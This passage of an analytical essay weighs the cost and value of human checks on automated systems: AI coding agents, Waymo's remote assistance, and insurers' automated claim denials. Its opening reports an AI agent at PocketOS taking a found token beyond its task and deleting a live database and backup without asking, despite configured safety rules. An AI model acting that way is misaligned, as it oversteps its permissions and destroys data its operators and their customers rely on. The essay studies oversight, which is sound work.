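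The agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. The token allowed every operation on Railway's interface, including deletion. The volume had the same name in the staging and live systems, and the command destroyed the live database along with its backup.

The deletion took nine seconds. Crane watched it happen at his computer but had no realistic chance to interrupt. Approving the agent's plan in advance would probably not have helped either, because the agent decided on the deletion only after it ran into the credential problem. A review of the result could only have discovered the damage, but a confirmation request immediately before the deletion could have prevented it.

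If Crane's time was worth $60 an hour, spending a minute reviewing that request would have cost $1. Without that review, PocketOS's customers lost reservation records, new sign-ups and other data, and Crane was still working to restore service 30 hours later. Thirty hours of his time would be worth $1,800 at the same rate, not counting lost business or the harm to rental companies. Even if people caught only 13.6% of mistaken deletions, as in Anthropic's experiment, a one-minute check would pay for itself as long as more than about one in 245 such deletions was a mistake.

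So the cost of the check doesn't explain why there wasn't one. Railway's interface carried out the command without requiring confirmation, and nothing restricted the token to the staging system. Crane had put explicit safety rules in the project's configuration, but they did not stop the deletion. The remaining safeguard was the agent's judgement about when to ask, and it went ahead without asking.

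A cheap check on rare, dangerous actions works only if someone sets it up in advance. At PocketOS, that would have meant finding the forgotten token and limiting what it could do, or adding a confirmation step for deletions. This setup takes time even if no accident ever happens, and the marginal cost of a check doesn't include that time. Railway could have added a confirmation step for all its customers at once, but PocketOS and the rental companies bore the immediate losses.

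PocketOS had a great deal to lose, yet its most dangerous action had no human check. The incident fits the claim that risky actions can get thin oversight, but not the explanation that firms neglect them because outsiders bear the harm. It is also a single case that became famous because it went badly, and deletions prevented by a confirmation request rarely get attention.

### What firms say they allow

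Surveys give a broader view of company policy but little information about how well people check. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports two surveys by the technology news site VentureBeat, which asked organisations that use autonomous agents whether they let agents change live systems after automated tests but no human review. The share that already allowed some such changes, or were preparing to within a year, was 75% in July 2026 and 56% in August.

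The August figure combines 32% that already allowed unreviewed changes with 24% that were working towards it. The first group allowed them for specific low-risk agents or changes, which is consistent with saving reviewers for more dangerous work. Another 42% expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future, up from 20% in July.

The two surveys can't establish that firms changed their minds, because each used a different, self-selected group of VentureBeat readers and panel members. The August survey had 140 respondents, of whom about 118 worked for organisations that use autonomous agents. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. A 19-point fall in a month is also very fast for company policy, so some of it probably reflects differences in who answered.

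People with the final say over AI purchases made up 53% of respondents in August, compared with 44% in July. This difference doesn't explain the fall, because they were more willing than others to allow unreviewed changes in both months, which should have raised the August figure. Within that group, the share willing to allow such changes fell from 88% to 61%.

Firms have some reason for caution. Among respondents whose organisations test AI systems before release, 61% said at least one agent or AI feature had passed those tests and then caused a failure that affected customers in the previous year. It is unknown whether human reviewers would have caught those failures.

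### The time people spend managing agents

Agents at Anthropic produce more than people can read. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. An employee who did nothing but supervise could therefore spend only 10 minutes on each hour of agent work.

Even non-technical employees would need half their working week just to read everything their agents wrote. At $60 an hour and 40 hours a week, that would cost $1,200 per person every week, and reading the output would not verify it. Employees have instead turned to "meta-work", such as monitoring groups of agents and building tools that show what they are doing. Meta-work grew from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive Claude sessions, according to *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez,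 2026).

Quiroz-Gutierrez also reports that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in sessions waiting for a person. Even this much waiting isn't necessarily expensive. Hochstein (2026) points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the report doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. If an agent finishes at noon and nobody needs the result until the next day, a three-hour wait for approval costs the business almost nothing.

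Anthropic is also an unusual employer because its staff build the agents and use them heavily. Most companies probably have fewer agents per employee. But they will face the same shortage of attention if their agents' output grows faster than their staff.

### Cost, coverage, catch rate and loss

The available figures come from different products and experiments, so they give only a rough picture of oversight in this setting.

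| Measure | Estimate for software agents |
|---|---|
| Marginal cost of a check | At $60 an hour, about $0.17 to approve a command in 10 seconds and just under $4 to review a finished web task, plus any delay |
| Coverage | A person is involved in about 73% of API calls, falling to 67% on the most complex tasks; the share they actually check is probably lower |
| Catch rate | 13.6% for a dangerous command among many routine ones; 54% for wrong answers when people know they are looking for errors |
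| Who bears the loss | Mostly the business that runs the agent when it damages internal systems, with an unmeasured share falling on customers |

If the people involved in 73% of calls checked every one of them, and caught dangerous commands as often as Anthropic's testers did, they would stop about 10% of all dangerous commands. This assumes that a dangerous command is as likely to reach a person as a harmless one. Good permission rules would raise the chance that a dangerous command reaches a person, and an agent that improvises with a forgotten token would lower it.

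## Driverless vehicles and other robots

A driverless car can injure people who never chose to use it, whereas a software agent that deletes a database mostly hurts the company running the agent. The car also leaves less time to intervene. The agent at PocketOS took nine seconds to delete the company's data, and a car at 30 mph covers about 120 metres in that time. Developers have still moved human overseers out of the car in stages, largely because keeping one in every car is expensive.

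### From safety driver to remote adviser

A safety driver sits behind the wheel while the software drives, and can brake or steer at any moment. The driver oversees nearly all of the driving, though their attention is likely to fade as errors become rarer. This saves no labour, because every car still needs a person. At an illustrative wage of $30 an hour, supervision costs $30 for each hour on the road.

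A remote driver controls the car from a desk, using its cameras. This also costs $30 an hour while the person is driving, so it saves money only if one person can cover several cars that rarely need a remote driver. Chinese regulators long required about one remote safety operator for every three vehicles but have since loosened the rule, according to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*. With one operator for every three vehicles, supervision costs $10 per vehicle-hour.

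Sending video to the remote driver and commands back to the car also causes a delay. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car moves 4 metres at 30 mph and 1.3 metres at 10 mph.

A remote adviser only responds to requests for help, and the software keeps driving. Most cars need no help at any given moment, so one adviser can serve dozens. But nobody is watching the road, so a person can no longer prevent a sudden collision.

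| Arrangement | Vehicles per person | Labour cost per vehicle-hour at $30 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Safety driver on board | 1 | $30 |
| Remote driver | 1 while driving | $30 |
| Remote safety operator under China's former rule | About 3 | $10 |
| Waymo's remote staff, February 2026 | About 43 | $0.70 |

### Waymo's staffing

Waymo reported in February 2026 that it had about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per person. Each week, the fleet provided over 400,000 rides and drove over four million miles. Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes 11,760 staff hours a week (70 × 168), which is at most 1.8 minutes per ride.

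At $30 an hour, those 1.8 minutes cost about $0.88. The cars drove about 10 miles for each ride, including miles without a passenger. If they averaged 15 mph, a safety driver would have spent 40 minutes on each ride, costing $20. The true cost gap is probably wider, since half of Waymo's remote staff work in the Philippines, where wages are lower.

The figure of 43 vehicles per person includes the whole fleet, some of which is charging or parked. If half the fleet were on the road, each person on duty would have covered about 21 vehicles. But the 70 people on duty include the team that responds to crashes and deals with the police, so fewer than 70 were free to handle routine requests from the cars.

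The fleet had grown to 4,000 vehicles by October, and the company aims to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Dimauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). Waymo now provides more than half a million paid rides a week (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). If only 70 people were still on duty, each would cover 57 vehicles and have 1.4 minutes per ride, although Waymo has probably hired more. Keeping February's ratio of vehicles to people would take about 470 people on duty for 20,000 vehicles.

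### What seven companies told Senator Markey

Senator Markey's office published its investigation of remote assistance in March 2026. Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox all refused to say how often their remote staff intervene. The companies that disclosed an average one-way delay reported figures from about 100 to 300 milliseconds. Only Waymo had remote staff abroad, and it requires them to hold a local driving licence rather than an American one.

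The office presents both the delays and the overseas staff as safety risks. The delays matter a great deal for remote driving but much less for advice, because an extra tenth of a second adds little to the several seconds a person takes to look at the scene and answer.

The companies stress in their replies that the software stays in control. Interiano (2026) wrote in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's remote specialists cannot drive its driverless trucks. If nobody answers a truck's request, the truck should still reach safety by itself, for example by pulling off the freeway. Tesla lets its staff take over a car as a last resort if it is stationary or moving at up to 2 mph, and then drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but said it had never used the tool outside training.

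The companies gave different reasons for withholding their intervention rates. Waymo said the figures would reveal its engineering progress to competitors. May Mobility said comparisons could mislead because companies measure interventions differently. That is a fair objection, but a regulator could resolve it by setting a common definition. Motional disclosed only that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now. This shows that its software handles such obstacles better, but not how often it still needs help.

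Several companies also hold the data needed to estimate how often remote staff are right. At Tesla, trained staff audit a random selection of help requests, and Waymo measures its remote staff on correctness and speed. Neither company published the results. Working conditions vary widely and probably affect those results. May Mobility gives remote staff a 10-minute break after every 75 minutes of work, while remote staff at Aurora work 12-hour shifts with lunch and other breaks.

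California's regulator now provides some of the data Waymo withheld. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that remote staff assisted stopped Waymo cars 161,824 times in the state between July and September. That is about 4 stops per 100 rides, or 4.9 per 1,000 miles. The rate per mile was the same in the previous quarter, so the number of stops needing help grew as fast as the number of miles driven.

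These stops are only part of human involvement, because a moving car can also request advice. Waymo says its software resolves most requests before anyone answers. A car that stopped and received remote help may not have needed it.

Waymo's remote staff still seem to have enough time usually. If the whole fleet had stopped for help at California's rate in February, they would have handled 19,600 stops a week, with 36 minutes of paid time for each. Waymo says a typical exchange lasts seconds. Staff have other duties, such as checking whether a car is clean, but much of the 36 minutes is probably spare capacity for busy periods.

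### A wrong answer about a school bus

Having time to answer doesn't guarantee a correct answer. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out, so Texas law required traffic to wait.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, describes the incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). After the Waymo car stopped, several human drivers went past the bus. The car's software sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. The findings are preliminary, and the NTSB has not yet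 determined the cause.

The car was already doing the right thing when it asked for human help, and the human's answer introduced an error. Waymo says its software can reject bad advice, and it may well have done so if a child had been in the way. But the software needed the fact it had asked about to recognize that the answer was wrong.

Markey's office wondered whether the assistant lacked an American licence or was looking at outdated images. A licence problem seems unlikely, since the assistant was in Michigan and only Waymo's overseas staff use foreign licences. A short delay in the images doesn't explain the mistake either, because the stop arms were still out when the car moved off. The assistant may simply have misread the scene, perhaps influenced by the other cars going past.

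Asking a person can increase the number of errors even if that person is usually right. Suppose a car judges 1,000 stopped buses and gets 10 wrong. An assistant who corrects 8 of those errors but wrongly contradicts 1% of the 990 correct judgements adds about 10 new errors, so the total rises from 10 to about 12. Waymo could avoid most of the new errors by having its cars wait unless two people agree that the bus has no active signals. That would take a second assistant's time and sometimes hold up traffic.

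The case doesn't show that Waymo's cars would do better without people. Waymo recalled its vehicles for a software update in December 2025, after Texas officials reported at least 19 illegal passes of stopped school buses since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). It is unclear how many of those passes involved remote staff. The illegal passes continued after the update, and the NTSB is also investigating one on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

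### When many cars need help at once

A shared pool of remote staff works well when cars need help at different times, but badly when one event affects them all. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights. Waymo had programmed its cars to request confirmation at dark lights, and it told a state hearing that the surge in requests caused a backlog, delays and congestion, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

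If 700 cars ask for help at once and 70 people take 30 seconds over each request, the last car waits five minutes for an answer. Cutting that wait to one minute would take 350 people. Paying them all year to cover a few bad hours would raise the cost of remote staff from $0.88 to $4.41 per ride. Letting the cars cross junctions where the traffic lights are out without asking, or taking some cars off the road, would probably be cheaper. Zoox told Markey that it already reduces the number of available robotaxis when its remote staff are overstretched.

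A backlog hurts Waymo, which loses fares and annoys passengers, but much of the harm falls on the city. San Francisco's agencies said in a filing published by the city's transport authority, SFMTA, that driverless vehicles directly affected the fire department's response in three cases during the power cut. Emergency dispatchers also faced long waits when they tried to reach the company. A firm that doesn't pay for the harm caused by a late fire engine has too little reason to employ extra staff for emergencies.

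Outsiders have had trouble measuring these harms. Waymo initially claimed that its data on stopped cars was confidential. It later chose to disclose the figures for the power cut but reserved the right to withhold others. The California Senate Committee on Transportation's *Autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes a bill, considered by the state Senate in April 2026, that would set requirements for remote assistants and local technicians.

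### Crashes per mile

Waymo's crash record suggests that its cars get little supervision mostly because they make fewer errors, rather than out of neglect. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on similar streets in the same cities, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
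|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

Waymo produced these figures, but outsiders can check much of the work because the crash reports are public. Peer-reviewed studies using similar methods found comparable results over shorter distances. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites one by Kusano and colleagues that found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles. In a later study covering 56.7 million miles, Waymo reports 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo's researchers were involved in both studies.

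Insurance claims are a different test because they depend on someone seeking payment. *Do autonomous vehicles outperform latest generation human driven vehicles* used claims data from the reinsurer Swiss Re and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles. Against newer cars with modern driver assistance, a harder comparison, the reductions were still 86% and 90%, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

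The comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, and Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. There is also too little data to compare death rates. The US has roughly one road death per 80 million miles driven, so human drivers would be expected to cause only about three deaths in the distance Waymo has covered.

Even so, putting safety drivers back would cost $2 million per million miles, at 15 mph and $30 an hour. Even if they prevented all 0.67 injury crashes over that distance, each one prevented would cost about $3 million. Very few of these crashes cause serious injuries, and many are other drivers' fault, so society could almost certainly prevent more harm by spending the money elsewhere. This is the case described earlier, in which errors are too rare for a check to be worth its cost.

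That calculation applies only to safety drivers. Waymo's driving record includes whatever help remote staff gave, so it can't show that the company could safely do without them or that hiring more would be wasteful. Crash rates also exclude the harm done when a car blocks a fire engine, or when it passes a school bus and no child happens to step out. The level of oversight could be efficient for preventing collisions but too low to prevent these other failures.

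Waymo's record doesn't justify thin supervision at other companies. Nuro told Senator Markey that it had driven over 1.7 million autonomous miles with no at-fault incidents. A fleet that had serious injury crashes as often as human drivers in Waymo's cities would still have about a 70% chance of having none over that distance. A company that has driven so few miles can't yet show that its errors are rare enough to justify removing the safety driver.

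### Why slow, light robots need fewer supervisors

A robot's weight and speed largely determine how much harm it does when it hits someone. A 35 kg pavement delivery robot at 4 mph has about 1/3,500 of the kinetic energy of a 2,200 kg car at 30 mph. A 36-tonne truck at 65 mph has about 77 times as much as the car.

An operator can cover more robots if the robots can stop safely and wait for help. A pavement robot that is unsure what to do can usually stand still until someone is free, so its operator can work through a queue. Suppose each robot needs help twice an hour for a minute at a time, and an operator costs $30 an hour. Thirty robots would take up all of the operator's time. If waiting does little harm, the operator could be busy 80% of the time and cover 24 robots, at $1.25 per robot-hour. If requests need a quick answer, the operator might have to be free 80% of the time and could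 cover only six, at $5 per robot-hour.

Even a small robot can cause harm by stopping. It can get in the way of traffic if it stops on a crossing, or force a wheelchair user into the road if it blocks a narrow pavement. The company may not notice these problems unless someone complains.

A driverless truck at 65 mph travels 29 metres a second, and stopping in a freeway lane is dangerous. The truck therefore needs software that can find a safe place to stop without help, which Aurora says its trucks have. Aurora did not disclose how many trucks each specialist covers, so it is unclear from the replies to Markey whether heavier vehicles get more supervision.

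Drones are light, but they cannot stop and switch off in mid-air, and their batteries limit how long they can wait for help. The American rules for small commercial drones that took effect in 2016 barred pilots from flying more than one at a time without a waiver. Giving one pilot several drones is safer if the drones can avoid obstacles and land by themselves, but bad weather can force a whole fleet to land at once, much as the power cut made many Waymo cars send requests for help at the same time.

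Humanoid robots move slowly, but they can do damage without hitting anyone, for example by leaving a stove on. A warehouse owner can keep people away from the robot and pay for any stock it breaks. In a home, a child or a frail person may be within reach, and a remote operator watching through the robot's cameras also sees inside the house.

When 1X opened orders for its home humanoid, NEO, in October 2025, it offered remote guidance from its staff for chores the robot hadn't learned. This help is closer to doing the work than to checking it. If an operator spends an hour guiding a robot through the laundry, the labour costs $30, and nobody else watches for the operator's mistakes. The cost falls only when the robot can do most of the chore alone, and then its owner may be the only person checking the result.

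### The four figures for Waymo

Waymo provides the most complete figures for driverless vehicles, though its catch rate remains unknown.

| Measure | Estimate for Waymo |
|---|---|
| Marginal cost of a check | About $0.25 for a 30-second answer at $30 an hour, plus any delay to the passenger and traffic |
| Coverage | At most about 4% of California rides include a stop with remote help; advice to moving cars is not counted |
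| Catch rate | Unpublished; close to zero for sudden collisions, because nobody watches continuously |
| Who bears the loss | Waymo through claims, recalls and lost fares; injured people and the city for harm it doesn't compensate |

The $0.25 figure applies when someone is already on duty and unoccupied. Waymo also pays people to be available, so each stop costs about $18 when all paid time is counted. Answering one more question on a quiet afternoon therefore costs almost nothing extra, while guaranteeing a quick answer during a city-wide power cut is expensive.

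## Back-office decisions

An office decision, such as whether to approve an insurance claim, can usually wait a day, while a driverless car may have less than a second to avoid a collision. People checking office decisions therefore have time to read the file, and they can often correct mistakes afterwards. Whether anyone does read the file depends largely on who loses money when the decision is wrong.

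### From file to appeal

Insurance claims, loan applications, benefit forms, job applications and invoices are all processed in much the same way. Software checks each file against a set of rules or scores it with a model, then either completes the case or drafts a decision for an employee to sign. If the person affected appeals, another employee may review the case.

Businesses call it "straight-through processing" when software completes a case without human involvement. Upstart, an American company whose software approves loans for partner banks, reported in 2025 that it had fully automated about 92% of its loans, from the first rate request to the payout. Lemonade, which sells home and pet insurance, has said that its software settles roughly half of its claims alone, and that it never lets AI reject one. Upstart's figure covers only loans that went ahead, so neither figure measures how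 carefully anyone reviews refusals.

Comparable figures for hiring are scarce. In a lawsuit against Workday, whose software screens job applications, Derek Mobley alleges that he received one rejection at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Probably nobody read that application, but a simple rule about qualifications could have rejected it as quickly as a model.

A high rate of automation can be harmless, as it is in paying suppliers. Software compares the invoice with the purchase order and the delivery record, pays if all three agree and sends any mismatch to a clerk. If the clerk earns $30 an hour and takes three minutes, the check costs $1.50. If the check catches 90% of errors and a wrong payment loses the firm $2,000, it pays for itself when more than about one invoice in 1,200 is wrong. Mismatched invoices are wrong far more often than that. The firm itself loses money when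 it overpays, and an underpaid supplier has its own copy of the invoice and will complain.

Like the lender in the earlier example, a health insurer has more reason to check its approvals than its refusals. If it wrongly refuses a claim, it keeps the money, and the patient or the doctor goes unpaid. The patient may be ill, may not know the rules, and has no purchase order to compare with the decision.

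### Cigna's bulk denials

In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Cigna's PXDX software compared each test or treatment with a list of the diagnoses that justified it. Former employees said that doctors signed off on denying the mismatched claims in batches, without opening the patients' files.

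A doctor signed every denial, so coverage was complete on paper. But a doctor who never opens the file can't see what the software missed, so the catch rate is close to zero. One denial was for a $350 vitamin D test that had confirmed a deficiency in the patient, Nick van Terheyden. On appeal, another Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden had no earlier record of a deficiency. An outside reviewer reversed the decision seven months after the test. Van Terheyden is a physician, so he was better placed to persist than most patients.

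The cost of manual review helps to explain the system. Former executives told ProPublica that the usual review by a nurse and then a doctor could cost a few hundred dollars per claim, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small claims without looking at them. In 2014, Cigna added a nerve test to the PXDX list after estimating that doing so would let it deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. At $300 each, manual denials would have cost $5.3 million, more than twice the saving.

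Before doctors began signing denials in 1.2 seconds, these claims were paid automatically, without careful review. Requiring a doctor to examine each denial had protected patients partly by making small claims unprofitable to deny, and that protection disappeared once the examination cost almost nothing.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In a fuller statement that July, Cigna Healthcare (2023) described PXDX as simple code-matching software rather than AI. It said the process covered about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, ran only after treatment and denied less than 1% of the company's claims. It added that doctors in Cigna's network should not bill patients for the refused amounts. These are reasonable points about the stakes, and a mismatched code may be a sound reason to refuse payment. But the statement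 gives no error rate, so it doesn't show whether the denials were right.

### Why few appeals make skipped checks cheap

Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses a $1,000 claim. It keeps the $1,000 unless the patient appeals and wins, in which case it pays the claim and also the cost of handling the appeal, say $300. If 10% of such patients appeal and they all win, the refusal saves the insurer an average of

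$1,000 − 0.1 × ($1,000 + $300) = $870.

When an AI system wrongly refuses a claim, a human check that caught the mistake would cost the insurer money and also oblige it to pay the claim. The insurer's loss from an error is therefore negative in the earlier break-even rule, and no error rate would justify the check. Appeals alone would change this only if at least 77% of wrongly refused patients appealed and won.

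Actual appeal rates are far below that. Cigna expected 5% of people to appeal a PXDX denial. KFF, an American health policy research organisation, reports in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of refusals of prior authorisation (approval before treatment) in Medicare Advantage. This is the privately run form of Medicare, the public insurance for older and disabled Americans. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) reports that people who buy plans on the federal marketplace appeal far less often after an insurer refuses to pay for treatment they have had.

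| Type of refusal | Share that people appeal | Share of appeals that succeed, at least in part |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, prior authorisation, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Traditional Medicare, prior authorisation, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% |
| Federal marketplace, in-network claims after treatment, 2024 | Under 1% | About 34% |

In Medicare Advantage, 11.5% of refusals were appealed and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded, so appeals reversed about 9% of all refusals. The share of refusals that were wrong would be about 9% if nobody else had a good case, and 81% if the people who didn't appeal had equally good cases. The true figure is probably somewhere between, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. Some reversals also happen because the doctor sends documents missing from the first request, so the original reviewer may have made no mistake.

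Many denials have nothing to do with medical judgement. In Word & Brown's *ACA Plans Denied 19% Of In-Network Claims In 2024*, the insurers' trade group AHIP attributes most denials to causes such as incomplete or duplicate claims and services outside the plan. KFF's marketplace figures partly support this, since lack of medical necessity made up only 5% of the reasons insurers gave. People who know a claim was a duplicate have no reason to appeal, but many others don't know they can. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 40% of consumers believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent expert.

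The threat of outside review seems to make insurers more careful. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds a refusal on appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Privately managed plans in Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, have no such automatic medical review, and neither do marketplace plans. In 2025, large insurers reversed 67% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, 47% in managed Medicaid and 43% in the marketplace, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). The health department's inspector general has suggested that automatic review may explain some of the gap, because insurers expect an outsider to check their decisions. The three programmes cover different people and treatments, so other explanations are possible.

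An insurer can lose in other ways from a wrong refusal. The untreated patient may later need a hospital stay that the same insurer has to cover, and employers may move their staff to a competitor. However, these losses are uncertain and take time to appear, while the refusal saves money immediately.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

Refusing nursing care after a hospital stay involves much more money than refusing a blood test. Medicare paid an average of $16,000 per stay in a skilled nursing facility in 2023, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*. A patient who can't get a place may go home too weak to manage, and could fall weeks before an appeal succeeds.

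HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* found that 19 Medicare Advantage insurers refused 12% of requests for these admissions in June 2024. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95% of those. The contractor naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, handled half of all requests and refused 14%, compared with 11% where insurers handled requests themselves. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth refusals that were appealed.

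In a companion report, HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, insurers reversed only 36% of appealed refusals for long-term hospitals and 43% for inpatient rehabilitation. By comparison, the first reviews of nursing facility requests seem to have been unusually poor, or based on unusually incomplete documents.

If 1,000 patients were wrongly refused and appealed at the rate the inspector general found, 171 would win. The insurer would avoid paying for the other 829 stays, which would cost $13.3 million at Medicare's average price. It would save less than that overall, because it would have to cover home care for some of these patients and hospital care for others.

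naviHealth also runs nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care. In November 2023, patients' families sued UnitedHealth, alleging that it used the program in place of doctors to cut off coverage. The inspector general's figures can't confirm this, because they concern admissions and don't identify the software involved. The complaint also alleges that the program had an error rate of 90%, on the grounds that over 90% of appealed refusals were reversed. That inference has the weakness described above, since it assumes that people who didn't appeal had equally good cases.

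UnitedHealth denies the central allegation. In Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson for its Optum division said that the tool guides families and carers on what help a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the member's plan. But the tool's guidance can still influence the person who decides. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* recounts an investigation by STAT, a health news site, which reported that managers had set staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the program projected. For a projected stay of 20 days, that is a margin of less than five hours. An employee who thinks a patient needs another week has to miss the target to act on that judgment.

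The families' remaining claims are for breach of contract. UnitedHealth told members in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, so the court can consider whether they did. In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on whether it designed nH Predict to replace doctors' judgement, how it evaluated and paid the staff concerned, and what its internal AI review board did (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). The company doesn't have to disclose the source code. The order also cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's refusal rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict.

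These documents could give outsiders their first good look at what share of errors an insurer's reviewers catch. The court has not yet ruled on whether the program made the decisions. The *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) shows that in August 2026 the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence.

### Laws that require a clinician

Several states have responded by requiring a person to make the decision. Since January 2025, California has required a physician or another qualified clinician to make any refusal based on medical necessity. Since September 2025, Texas has barred automated systems from making such refusals, in whole or in part. Arizona's law, in force since July 2026, goes further by requiring an insurer's medical director to review each refusal individually and use independent medical judgement, without relying solely on a recommendation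 from any other source.

State laws generally don't apply to Medicare Advantage or to the plans that large employers fund themselves. A federal rule already requires Medicare Advantage insurers to have a physician or another suitable professional review refusals made on medical grounds. The rule was in force in 2024, when these insurers reversed four-fifths of the refusals that people appealed.

Medicare Advantage insurers could afford careful review of every refusal. If doctors costing $150 an hour had spent ten minutes on each of the 4.1 million refusals in 2024, the work would have taken about 683,000 hours and cost $103 million, or roughly $3 for each of the programme's 33 million members. Even at the $300 that a full manual denial might cost, the total would be about $37 per member. The larger expense would be the treatment insurers would have to pay for once doctors found the wrong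 refusals.

None of the three state laws sets a minimum review time or requires insurers to test how many wrong refusals their clinicians catch. Arizona's law clearly bars signing a batch of unread files, but enforcing it requires measuring how long reviewers spend on files and how often they disagree with the software, and the insurer holds the records needed to do that.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

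Since January 2026, private technology companies have used AI to review requests for certain procedures in six states under a federal Medicare pilot called WISeR. Traditional Medicare had seldom required approval in advance. A clinician must review every refusal, according to *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, but the companies earn a share of what Medicare saves when they refuse a request. Mondaq's *Coming January 2026* notes that several states prohibit this kind of pay when commercial plans decide whether to pay a claim.

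CMS has tried to make wrong refusals costly for the companies. A company gets no payment if a refusal is reversed, and lower payments if its decisions are inaccurate or late. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like, and the company pays for each new review without earning a second fee for the same patient and service. CMS also audits decisions.

The threat of losing the fee on appeal probably does little to deter wrongful refusals. Suppose a company earns $200 for a refusal and nothing for an approval. At the 2022 rates for traditional Medicare, appeals would reverse only 1.8% of refusals, so the company would keep about $196 per refusal on average. Resubmissions and audits therefore have to provide most of the deterrence, and they may well do so, since resubmitting a request is much easier than appealing.

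Use of the targeted procedures has fallen. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises a study by Neprash and Barnett that compared the six states with others over the first six months. Epidural steroid injections fell by about 15% and the other targeted services by about 20%, with no significant change in untargeted services. CMS chose the targeted procedures because it considers them prone to waste and fraud, so some of the fall is probably an improvement. But the study counted procedures, so it can't separate useless injections from needed ones.

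Delay is the best-documented harm. According to federal records reviewed in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026), CMS challenged four of the six companies in the first three months. New Jersey's contractor had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some of them 23 days old, though it was supposed to decide within three days. CMS also told Washington's contractor that its pattern of denials raised questions. In a survey of 16 Washington hospitals, approval alone now took four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to have within about two weeks.

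The companies that replied mostly blamed a rushed start. The digital rights group that obtained the records takes a harsher view, and Cohen (2026) writes in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* that the records include reports of harm to patients. Hanson cautions that the letters don't establish that anyone lost necessary care. A Senate attempt to end the pilot failed along party lines in July (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). The pilot was still running in early December, and CMS has not published how often its clinicians overrule the software.

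### Benefit agencies that removed the caseworker

Two government systems show what can happen when an agency drops the human check altogether. Both predate current AI and used fixed rules rather than machine learning.

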